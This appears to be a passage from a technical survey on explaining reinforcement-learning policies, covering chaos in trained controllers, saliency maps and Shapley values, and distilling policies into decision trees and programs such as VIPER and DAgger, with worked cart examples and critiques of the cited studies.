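A positive Lyapunov exponent λ means that tiny differences grow exponentially, which limits prediction even when nothing is random. An error grows about 2.7-fold in a time of 1/λ. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ as the horizon beyond which predictions are effectively meaningless, but the useful horizon also depends on the size of the initial error. With λ = 0.1 per step, 1/λ is ten steps, but an initial error of 0.0001 takes 92 steps to reach 1.

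Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies trained on seven deterministic simulated tasks. For each task, they trained three policies with each of SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. They then followed small disturbances for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states, rescaling the disturbances every ten steps to keep them small.

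| Tasks | No action | SAC and TD3 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point mass; balancing or swinging up a pole | Zero | Negative | Positive |
| Two-legged standing, walking and running; HalfCheetah-style running | Zero | Positive | Positive |

Wherever the largest exponent was positive, the sum of all the exponents was negative, so differences grew in some directions while the overall volume of nearby states shrank. This is the usual sign of chaos, in which motion stays within bounds but cannot be predicted far ahead. In one walking task, changing the torso's initial angle by up to 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps and widely varying total rewards.

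Chaotic motion does not always make rewards unpredictable. On the three simple tasks, the rewards of DreamerV3 policies converged after a disturbance even though the states did not. Discounting can also offset the growth of differences, but Young and Pugeault cite a proof that the return can lose its smoothness once λ exceeds −ln γ, which is only about 0.01 per step for γ = 0.99. If it does, a smooth value map would hide sharp variations in the true values.

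Young and Pugeault infer from the zeros in the second column that the trained policies create the instability. That comparison is weak for the walking tasks, since a robot that takes no action falls over and lies still. *GIFT* (2026) makes a better comparison, between trained policies before and after fine-tuning for stability. Its estimated exponents, from 100 starting states per task, were lower after fine-tuning in every system tested. For a humanoid trained to walk with SAC, paths that began 0.0001 apart stayed close together after fine-tuning. At least part of the sensitivity therefore came from the original policies, not the tasks.

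### When a small Jacobian gives no protection

How well a small J protects a policy from sensor errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose the cart's sensor always reads δ too high. Under the rule a = −k(s + δ), the cart stops when the reading is zero, at s = −δ, whether k is 0.618 or 0.1. A smaller k only makes it take longer to get there. If the error is instead random and independent at each step, a smaller k helps. The standard deviation of the cart's position is 0.67 times that of the noise when k = 0.618, and 0.23 times when k = 0.1.

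In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) found a similar gap between J and closed-loop behavior in simulated robot arms. The policies learned from human demonstrations rather than rewards, on tasks such as picking up a can. Malili added random noise to the object's recorded position during training and asked how much the policies learned to discount that reading.

To measure this, Malili moved the observed object by 5 mm in each direction and recorded the change in the arm's planned movement. The test used 200 states from before the arm grasped anything, minus those where actions were close to their limits and J would have been misleadingly small. The gain ratio α compares the result with the Jacobian of a policy trained without noise:

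α = Σ J_noisy J_clean / Σ J_clean²,

summed over all entries and test states. An α of 1 means that the policy responds to the reading as strongly as the clean policy does, and 0 means no response along the clean policy's pattern.

The policies discounted the reading far more than the spread of object positions in the demonstrations would justify. Malili's explanation is that people steer towards the object, so the arm's own position gives away where the object is. If V is the variance of the error in that clue and s² the variance of the noise, the best way to combine the two gives

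α = V/(V + s²).

For one type of policy on the can task, α was about 0.25 with 12 mm of noise, which implies a V of 48 mm². With 24 mm of noise, the formula then gives 0.08, and Malili measured 0.087. Ten such predictions, all recorded before the policies were trained, had an average error of 0.025. A standard statistical model that estimated V from the demonstrations was off by 0.37.

When the policy runs, the arm's position is no longer a useful clue, because the policy now moves the arm and its earlier mistakes affect that position. Malili shifted the reading of the object's position by a constant 10 mm and measured how far the arm's aim moved. In all 15 policies suitable for the test, the aim moved by a larger fraction of the shift than expected from α, and in eight it moved by almost the full 10 mm.

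The policies that looked most robust were also the least successful. On the can task, one type of policy succeeded every time if trained without noise, but only 22% of the time if trained with 24 mm of noise, even when tested with perfect readings. Malili then used α to predict success rates at two new levels of training noise. The predictions were 76% and 40%, and the actual rates were 76% and 38%. The amount of training noise predicted these rates about as well as α did, so the experiment does not show that a small Jacobian caused the failures.

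## Perturbation, saliency maps and Shapley values

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, so for a cart that is pushing left at full strength at s = 5 it is zero. Perturbation methods make a larger change. The analyst removes, blurs or replaces part of the input and records the change in the action or the value estimate:

change = π(s′) − π(s),

where s′ is the altered input. For the cart at 5, the result depends on what replaces the 5:

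| Replacement for s = 5 | Action | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.618 | 0.382 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −5 | 1 | 2 |

All five rows are correct. Replacing 5 with 3 shows that the cart would push just as hard if it were closer, and replacing it with 0 shows that it would not push at all if it were at the mark. For this policy, a reading of 0 means that the cart has arrived, so replacing a reading with 0 is not a neutral way to delete it.

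Averaging over many replacements still requires choosing where they come from. If they come from a 100-step run starting at 5, the actions add up to −5, the total displacement, so the average action is −0.05 and the change is 0.95. If they come from only the first five steps of that run, the average action is −0.92 and the change is 0.08.

### Blurring an Atari screen

Covering part of a screen with a grey square removes an object but adds edges that were not there before. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a blur instead. For each chosen pixel they computed an altered frame

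I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is largest at the chosen pixel and fades with distance, with a standard deviation of five pixels. The saliency of that location for the actor and for the critic is then

S_π = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖² and S_V = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²,

where u is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 altered frames per map.

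Squaring removes the sign, so the map cannot show whether an object made the action more or less likely. The actor's formula also responds to changes that don't affect the policy. With four actions, a blur that raised every score by 1 would give a saliency of 2 but leave every action probability unchanged.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted almost nothing but the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits this predictable opponent. A less damning explanation is that the agent has a memory and the blur affects only the latest frame, so the agent could still work out the ball's position from earlier frames.

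A test with a known answer provided better evidence. The researchers trained networks to copy an expert's actions, with added pixels at the top of the screen revealing the expert's choice. Control networks got random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust. That rose to 58.1% after they saw the same videos with saliency maps.

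### Saliency for one action

In chess, removing a queen changes the value of almost every move, so a map based on changes in value will highlight the queen even if it has nothing to do with the move in question. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to avoid this. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), summed over all actions b.

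Let Δp be the fall in the chosen action's share when the analyst removes a piece. SARFA also computes the shares of the other actions among themselves, before and after, and measures how much they have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The saliency is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

K = 1/(1 + D), S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent plays the first. Removing each of three pieces has these effects:

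| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in Q of the chosen move | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that helps every move equally | −1, −2, −3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One that the chosen move relies on | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| One that was blocking the third move | 2, 1, 4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The fall in Q ranks the first piece highest, and Δp alone ranks the third piece highest. SARFA ranks the second piece highest, as intended, but still gives the blocking piece a score of 0.51, although Puri and colleagues say that such pieces should not be salient. The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward would double the Q-values and change the saliencies without changing the best move.

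Puri and colleagues gave 40 club-level players 15 chess puzzles, with or without saliency maps for the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish. Players solved 56.7% without a map and 72.4% with SARFA's. Accuracy fell to 40.8% with maps from the blur method's formula and 24.6% with maps based on the fall in Q. The paper describes the Q-based maps as marginally better than none, which its own figures contradict. The study shows that SARFA's maps make good hints, but a map could help players by marking the pieces that matter in the position, whether or not Stockfish's calculation depended on them.

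### What Shapley values divide up

Removing inputs one at a time can miss their joint effect. If two sensors always agree and the policy needs only one of them, removing either may change nothing. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of known and unknown inputs. For n inputs, let v(C) be the quantity of interest when only the inputs in the set C are known. The share of input i is

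φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

summed over every set C that leaves out i. Equivalently, reveal the inputs one by one in a random order, note how much v changes when i appears, and average over all orders. The shares add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* distinguishes three choices of v. For the action, v is the average probability of that action over the visited states that match the known inputs. For the value estimate, v is the critic's average output over the same states. For the return, v is the return the agent would get if it had only the known inputs whenever it was in this state and all inputs in every other state.

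The paper's example is the sign-following agent mentioned earlier, which is a car. At the first junction both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes, while a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. In this example, the direction and distance on the signs always receive equal shares:

| Quantity divided | Share of each input, first junction | Share of each input, second junction |
|---|---|---|
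| Probability of the chosen turn | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Value estimate | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the agent turns but not its return. The sign lowers the value estimate because it shows that the goal is still far away. According to the paper, several earlier studies computed Shapley values for the value function, but these values do not explain behavior. In noughts and crosses between two perfect players, every game is a draw, so the value is always zero and each square's Shapley value is also zero. Yet the squares the opponent has taken strongly affect the return, because the agent needs them to work out where it must block.

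The car follows only the direction, so it may seem odd that distance gets half the credit for the turn. This happens because the car passes just two junctions, and either input is enough to tell them apart. The alternative is to fill in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, which gives an unused input a share of zero but can create combinations that never occur. The cart's two sensors show both problems. With both reading 5 and replacements from the 100-step run, the shares of the action are:

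| Policy | Matching states: first, second sensor | Independent replacement: first, second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first sensor | −0.475, −0.475 | −0.95, 0 |
| Uses the average | −0.475, −0.475 | −0.475, −0.475 |
| Mostly uses the difference | −0.475, −0.475 | 0.515, −1.465 |

The three policies are indistinguishable when the calculation uses matching states. Independent replacement distinguishes them, but only by testing readings such as 5 and 0 together. For the third policy, it attributes a push to the right to the first sensor, although the policy never pushes right while the sensors agree. The paper favors matching states on the grounds that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. That is reasonable for someone asking what information predicts the action, but an engineer worried about a broken sensor needs the values from independent replacement.

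Averaging the shares over all the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them, also fails to summarise a whole policy. Each input's average share of an action's probability is then exactly zero, because v(C) has the same average for every C. The paper warns against reading Shapley values as causes, and corrects an earlier paper in which the same researchers had accidentally swapped the shares of a taxi's x and y coordinates and interpreted the swapped values.

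### Testing saliency claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they examined, 11 used the maps to support claims about an agent's behavior, with 46 claims in total. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behavior. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment.

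Some claims were too vague to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues claimed that a submarine agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues doubt that this can be disproved, although it would be testable if "misunderstood" meant, say, that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies. They recommend stating claims in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behavior results.

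They then tested three such claims using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. Unlike blurring pixels, moving an enemy in Toybox produces a screen that the game could draw. They trained an A2C agent for each of two games and made saliency maps in three ways: computing the Jacobian, blurring pixels as Greydanus and colleagues did, and hiding whole objects.

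The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to recognise a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response therefore depends on the tunnel's location, which counts against the idea that it learned a general concept of a tunnel. But the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in the usual place.

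The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The agent might have been using the score to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
- fixing it for the whole game;
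- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. So the maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they gave little indication of which changes would lower the reward. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper describes all but one of these four correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix shows that three are significant, though weak.

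The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so the paper's report of no correlation is too strong. When the researchers deliberately moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that changes during play, such as the player's location, may have produced the original pattern. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

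### Scoring the maps

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five perturbation methods on DQN agents for four games. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, which should change any map that describes what the network learned. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when only the output layer was random. Measuring the effect on the chosen action alone, instead of on all the actions, largely fixed this.

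In a second test, the researchers started from a completely covered screen and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time. If the map is good, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. No method did well in every version of this test. The results for SARFA in Pac-Man, scored by the chosen action's advantage over 1,000 states, show why:

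| Map | Starting from a black screen | Starting from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, covering areas with black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurring areas | Close to a random map | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA with black squares easily beat a random map on one version and lost to it on the other. As with the cart at 5, each score applies to a particular kind of replacement. SARFA was best at capturing the choice of action, while covering squares was best at capturing the value of the state. In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, the other methods regularly highlighted the game score, but SARFA never did.

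Shapley values have an exact definition, so researchers can check how accurate an approximation is. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it uses every subset of the inputs, and 36 inputs have about 69 billion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict v when some inputs are hidden and another to predict the shares directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, the average squared error fell below 0.01. In versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training converged after about two million updates in total. The exact values for these larger versions are unknown, so convergence does not show that the shares are accurate.

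A simpler version of the method samples one matching state at each update and doesn't need the first network. In the small game, it halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v. Continuous states remain difficult because the method requires identifying the states that match a partly hidden one, and recorded experience contains few of them. Beechey and Şimşek leave user studies to future work. In the 2025 goal-identification study described earlier, people shown saliency maps did no better than chance.

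### From one action to a whole episode

An input can have no effect on the next action and still determine how the episode ends. Suppose the cart starts at 5 with its sensor stuck at 3. Its first four pushes are correct, but at position 1 it should push less hard and instead continues at full strength, passes the mark and never comes back. If the sensor reads 0 on the first step only, the first action changes from −1 to 0, but the cart loses just one step and 25 points of return.

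Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of effect in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*. They examined a trained network that controls a simulated humanoid robot and has 3,609 units labelled after fruit fly neurons. The network carries the activity of these units, its motor memory, from one time step to the next. Its training history is undocumented, though its metadata describes it as a distilled policy. It completed 61 of 63 walking trials on flat ground, rough ground, slopes and steps.

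The researchers planned six replacements in advance and applied each one separately at 252 states recorded during 21 of these trials. They measured the largest change in any of the network's 15 outputs, without letting the altered action affect the robot:

| Replacement for one step | Median change |
|---|---|
| Depth image, replaced in three different ways | 0 |
| Memory of the depth-processing branch, set to zero | 0 |
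| Body readings, command and previous action, set to zero | 1.51 |
| Motor memory, set to zero (excluding first steps) | 2.44 |

They then repeated the 21 trials with the motor memory set to zero before every step. The intact network had succeeded in 19, but now it failed in all 21, and every trial ended within 1.3 seconds. This is much stronger evidence than the one-step figure that walking depends on the memory, because feedback might have corrected a single wrong action. Greydanus and colleagues had tried a gentler test on their Atari agents, shrinking the memory by 1% for one step. The change had the greatest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but they acknowledged that any disturbance might matter most then.

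The repeated reset does not show what the motor memory contains, and it also removes the units' influence on one another within each update. The body readings include the direction of gravity as a vector of length 1, so setting them all to zero describes a posture that no robot could have. The value of 1.51 for this group therefore confirms that the network uses these inputs, but it is a poor guide to how the network would respond to a realistic error in one of them.

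The exact zeros for depth do not establish that the network ignores depth images. Guan and colleagues gave it an artificial depth image of all zeros throughout every trial, and the depth branch's output was zero in all 37,785 recorded steps. They replaced that image with two uniform images and an alternating pattern, each for one step. A branch with its own memory might need several steps of a real scene, such as an approaching staircase, before its output changes. Testing that would require running the trials with a working depth camera and then replacing its images.

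## Extracting decision trees and programs

To describe a whole policy, researchers often fit a "student" model, such as a decision tree or a short program, to the actions of the trained network, called the "teacher". This is a form of imitation learning. The network is a convenient teacher because it needs very little computation to label any state with an action, even a state it would never reach by itself.

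### Errors that compound

The simplest approach is to record the teacher's own runs and fit the student to them. Suppose an analyst records the clipped cart policy for 100 steps from s = 5 and fits a tree with three leaves, each holding one constant action. The tree with the smallest squared error is:

- if s > 1.5, a = −1;
- if 0.69 < s ≤ 1.5, a = −0.618;
- otherwise, a = −0.004.

The last number is the average of the 95 small pushes that the policy makes close to the mark. On the recorded states, the tree's average squared error is only 0.0006. When the tree controls the cart, it copies the teacher exactly for five steps, but then the cart creeps left by 0.004 per step. The cart crosses the mark after about 100 steps and keeps going, because the recording contained no positions on the left where the teacher pushes right. After 1,000 steps, the cart is 3.6 left of the mark.

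Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the student π differs from the teacher π*, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

If the student's error rate is ε per step, the chance that it makes a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. The first mistake may lead to states unlike any in the training data, where the student can lose up to 1 at every remaining step, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is 1,000, the largest loss possible. In some problems the loss does grow with T².

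Ross and colleagues saw the same failure in a kart-racing game. A controller trained only on a person's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added to the training data, because the laps were all similar and rarely included recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a student often got stuck against obstacles because its teacher always jumped from further back, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

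Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gathers training data from the student's own runs:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a student.
2. Run the student, and label every state it visits with the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new student.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the student that does best in a separate test.

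For the cart, the second round adds hundreds of positions to the left of the mark, almost all labelled with a push to the right, so the new tree turns the cart around. In the kart game, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

DAgger also has a better bound. After N rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. ε_N is the average loss of the best student of the permitted kind on the states gathered over all N rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The result assumes that:

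- the cost of each step is between 0 and 1;
- the training loss is never smaller than the rate of disagreement;
- the loss is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, or the learning method has an equivalent guarantee;
- each round supplies unlimited data, and N is roughly proportional to uT.

A version for limited data needs more rounds. If u is 5 and the error rate is again 0.1%, the extra cost over 1,000 steps is about 5 plus the constant. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over the first bound disappears. The bound also doesn't guarantee that ε_N is small, and more data won't help when no tree of the permitted size can match the teacher.

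*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares the two approaches on recent PPO agents. The students were ordered lists of if–then rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, with between 2 and 12 bins for each input feature. On LunarLander, students fitted only to the teacher's runs crashed the lander at every bin count, with returns between −467 and −240, even though finer bins made them agree with the teacher more often. With DAgger, the return rose from −201 with the coarsest bins to 155 with the finest, compared with the teacher's 221. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the two approaches did about equally well, probably because small errors tend to correct themselves in that task.

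### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, goes through these steps:

1. Run the teacher in the first round and the latest tree in every later round, and collect the states visited.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), calculated from the teacher's values.
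4. Draw a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it with CART, a standard method that adds one test at a time.
5. After the last round, run all the trees and keep the one with the best return.

The weight is the difference in expected return between following the teacher and taking the worst available action once. It is small in states where the choice of action hardly matters.

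Take the version of the cart that can only push left at full strength or do nothing. Suppose one leaf of the tree has to cover two positions, of which one appears nine times in the data and the other once:

| Position | Times in data | Teacher's action | Q of pushing left | Q of doing nothing | Weight | Times × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 | Do nothing | −1.64 | −1.28 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
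| 3 | 1 | Push left | −16.62 | −25.62 | 9.00 | 9.0 |

Without weights, the leaf's action would be to do nothing, which agrees with the teacher nine times out of ten. With VIPER's weights, position 3 makes up about three-quarters of the training set, so the action becomes a push to the left. This agrees with the teacher only one time in ten, but its nine mistakes add up to a loss of 3.2, while the single mistake from doing nothing would have meant a loss of 9.

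The weight is less precise with more than two actions, because it depends on the worst action rather than the one the tree is likely to choose by mistake. With the five actions in the earlier table of Q-values, position 3 has a weight of 27 because a full push to the right lowers the Q-value by that much. Choosing −0.5 instead of −1 would lower it by only 3.5.

For teachers with no Q, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. If a teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the weight is 6.9 whether the less likely action would be fatal or harmless. If the teacher has a critic, any errors in the critic affect the weights but not the labels, which come from the policy.

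Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a general version of the method that is like DAgger's but without the factor u, because the loss already weights each mistake. The proof needs a convex loss, which tree fitting does not have, so they describe VIPER itself as a heuristic. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) overlook this restriction in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* when they write that such a procedure is guaranteed to find a student that performs well on the states it visits.

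In practice, the weights made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the maximum score of 21 in Atari Pong, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. The teacher network played from the screen, but the trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so the trees cannot show how the network finds the ball in the image.

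### Proving things about a tree

A small tree divides the states into a few regions with one action in each, so a proof can deal with the regions one at a time. Here is a tree for the cart:

- if s > 0.5, push left by 1;
- if s < −0.5, push right by 1;
- otherwise, do nothing.

From any position above 1, the cart moves one unit closer to the mark. Between 0.5 and 1, it lands between −0.5 and 0, where it stays. The same happens in reverse on the left. So we can tell without a simulation that the cart always comes to rest within 0.5 of the mark.

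Bastani and colleagues automated arguments of this kind in 2018. One of their test problems was a simplified Pong with a single paddle at the bottom and walls on the other sides. The ball's motion is linear between bounces and so are the tree's tests, so the game and the tree together can be written as a list of linear conditions. The ball always reaches the bottom, so the tree never loses if the ball is always on its way back up within 40 steps. The researchers gave the conditions to Z3, a program that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, and used it to search for a start from which the ball gets past the paddle.

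The 31-node tree had played perfectly in test games, but the Z3 solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Either adding one condition at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 fixed the problem. Z3 then proved, in under five seconds, that each repaired version never loses.

Their other proofs were more limited:

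| Task | Tree | What they proved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright while the cart moves right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps, using a linear approximation of the motion |
| Bring the pole and cart to rest | 3 nodes, with linear formulas in the leaves | They settle if every state variable starts within 0.03 of the target, using a polynomial approximation |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How far each of five sampled states can change before the action does |

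For the first task, the proof covers only the first 10 steps of a 200-step test run. For the second, neither the original network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues got a stable tree by using a controller from classical control theory as the teacher instead. For Atari Pong, each calculation took less than three seconds. Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states with a network trained for the game, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This comparison covers only one property and used 2018 tools on small problems.

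### Searching for a program

A program can express things that a tree with fixed actions can't, such as a running total of past errors. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches for programs with a method called NDPS. The user first supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that restricts the program's form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows if–then–else rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller adds three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

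NDPS searches for a program that imitates a trained network, called the teacher. Searching directly for the program with the highest return works badly because a small edit can change the return erratically. NDPS first generates several programs that act like the teacher and starts from the one with the best return. In each round, it runs the current program, adds some of the situations encountered to the data, and labels them with the teacher's actions, as DAgger does. It then tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the teacher's. The search ends when the return stops improving.

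The program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The same PID controller handles both cases. Someone who knows the sensor scales can understand the rule in a minute or two.

Verma and colleagues also reported that their programs coped better than the networks with tracks not used in training, which they attributed to the restrictions in the sketch. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs were simply driving more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed:

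| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100% finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100% finished) |

Most of the cautious networks that learned their training track also finished tracks they had never seen, so a policy does not have to be a program to generalize to new tracks. On Aalborg, they were even faster than the program. However, only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg.

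On the four tracks where the original networks crashed and the program finished, the program is also a poor description of its teacher.

### How far trees fall short of their teachers

In May 2026, Hu, Zhang and Baier (*DiPRL*) compared VIPER with its PPO teachers, using three random seeds and trees at most six levels deep. They also tested their own method, DiPRL, which has no teacher. It trains a mixture of possible if–then programs on the reward and gradually forces the mixture to settle on one program.

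| Task | PPO teacher | VIPER tree | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 260 |

VIPER matched its teacher on CartPole and came close on Acrobot and MountainCar, where it also beat DiPRL. It lost over 40% of the return on LunarLander and on DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. However, its LunarLander results varied widely between seeds.

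Hu and colleagues attribute these losses to imitation. The shape of the students may also contribute, because a VIPER tree tests one feature at a time, while each DiPRL condition is a weighted sum of features. Their CartPole program has a single condition:

if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, push left; otherwise push right,

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate this sloping boundary with steps. Garrido-Merchán proves how quickly the steps multiply for threshold rules. If each of d features has B bins, a sloping boundary passes through roughly Bᵈ⁻¹ cells of the grid. With 12 bins, that is on the order of 1,700 cells for CartPole's four features and 36 million for LunarLander's eight. A short list can't follow such a boundary closely, and on LunarLander the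 lists never agreed with the teacher in more than about 78% of its states.

### Changing the features instead of the algorithm

DoorKey may have a different explanation, which Garrido-Merchán's study in July 2026 helps to identify. It trained PPO agents on an 8 × 8 version of the game and extracted five students from each. Two of the students were trees that received the coordinates of the agent and the objects. The other two trees and the Prolog list received relational features, such as whether the agent is facing the key or which move leads along the shortest path to the door. All five then played on grids of other sizes without further training. The returns below are averages over the middle half of 15 seeds:

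| Policy | Features | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (training) | 16 × 16 | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO teacher | – | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog list | Relational | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| CART tree | Relational | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER tree | Relational | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART tree | Coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
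| VIPER tree | Coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

Changing the algorithm made almost no difference when the trees used relational features, but replacing those features with coordinates, with the algorithm fixed, reduced the return on the largest grid from nearly perfect to zero. A test such as "is the agent's column at least 5?" means something different when the grid changes size. The trees with coordinates also misrepresented the teacher, which performed well on the new sizes.

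The VIPER tree with coordinates scored 0.505 on its training grid, close to the 0.55 that Hu and colleagues report. The two studies may have used different grids and features, but the similar scores suggest that much of VIPER's shortfall on DoorKey came from its inputs, since it matched the teacher when given better ones.

Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar with networks. In Karel, a family of grid puzzles, PPO networks that received the whole grid scored almost zero on 100 × 100 versions of five tasks. Networks that received only a few local facts and their own previous action scored perfectly on four of the five. These networks also had a simpler architecture, so the inputs may not fully explain their better scores.

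Performance doesn't depend only on the features. In CartPole, which has no objects to relate to one another, the Prolog lists scored almost 80 points lower than CART and VIPER trees, averaged over the different numbers of bins. The trees scored higher with all 15 seeds.

### How readable is the result?

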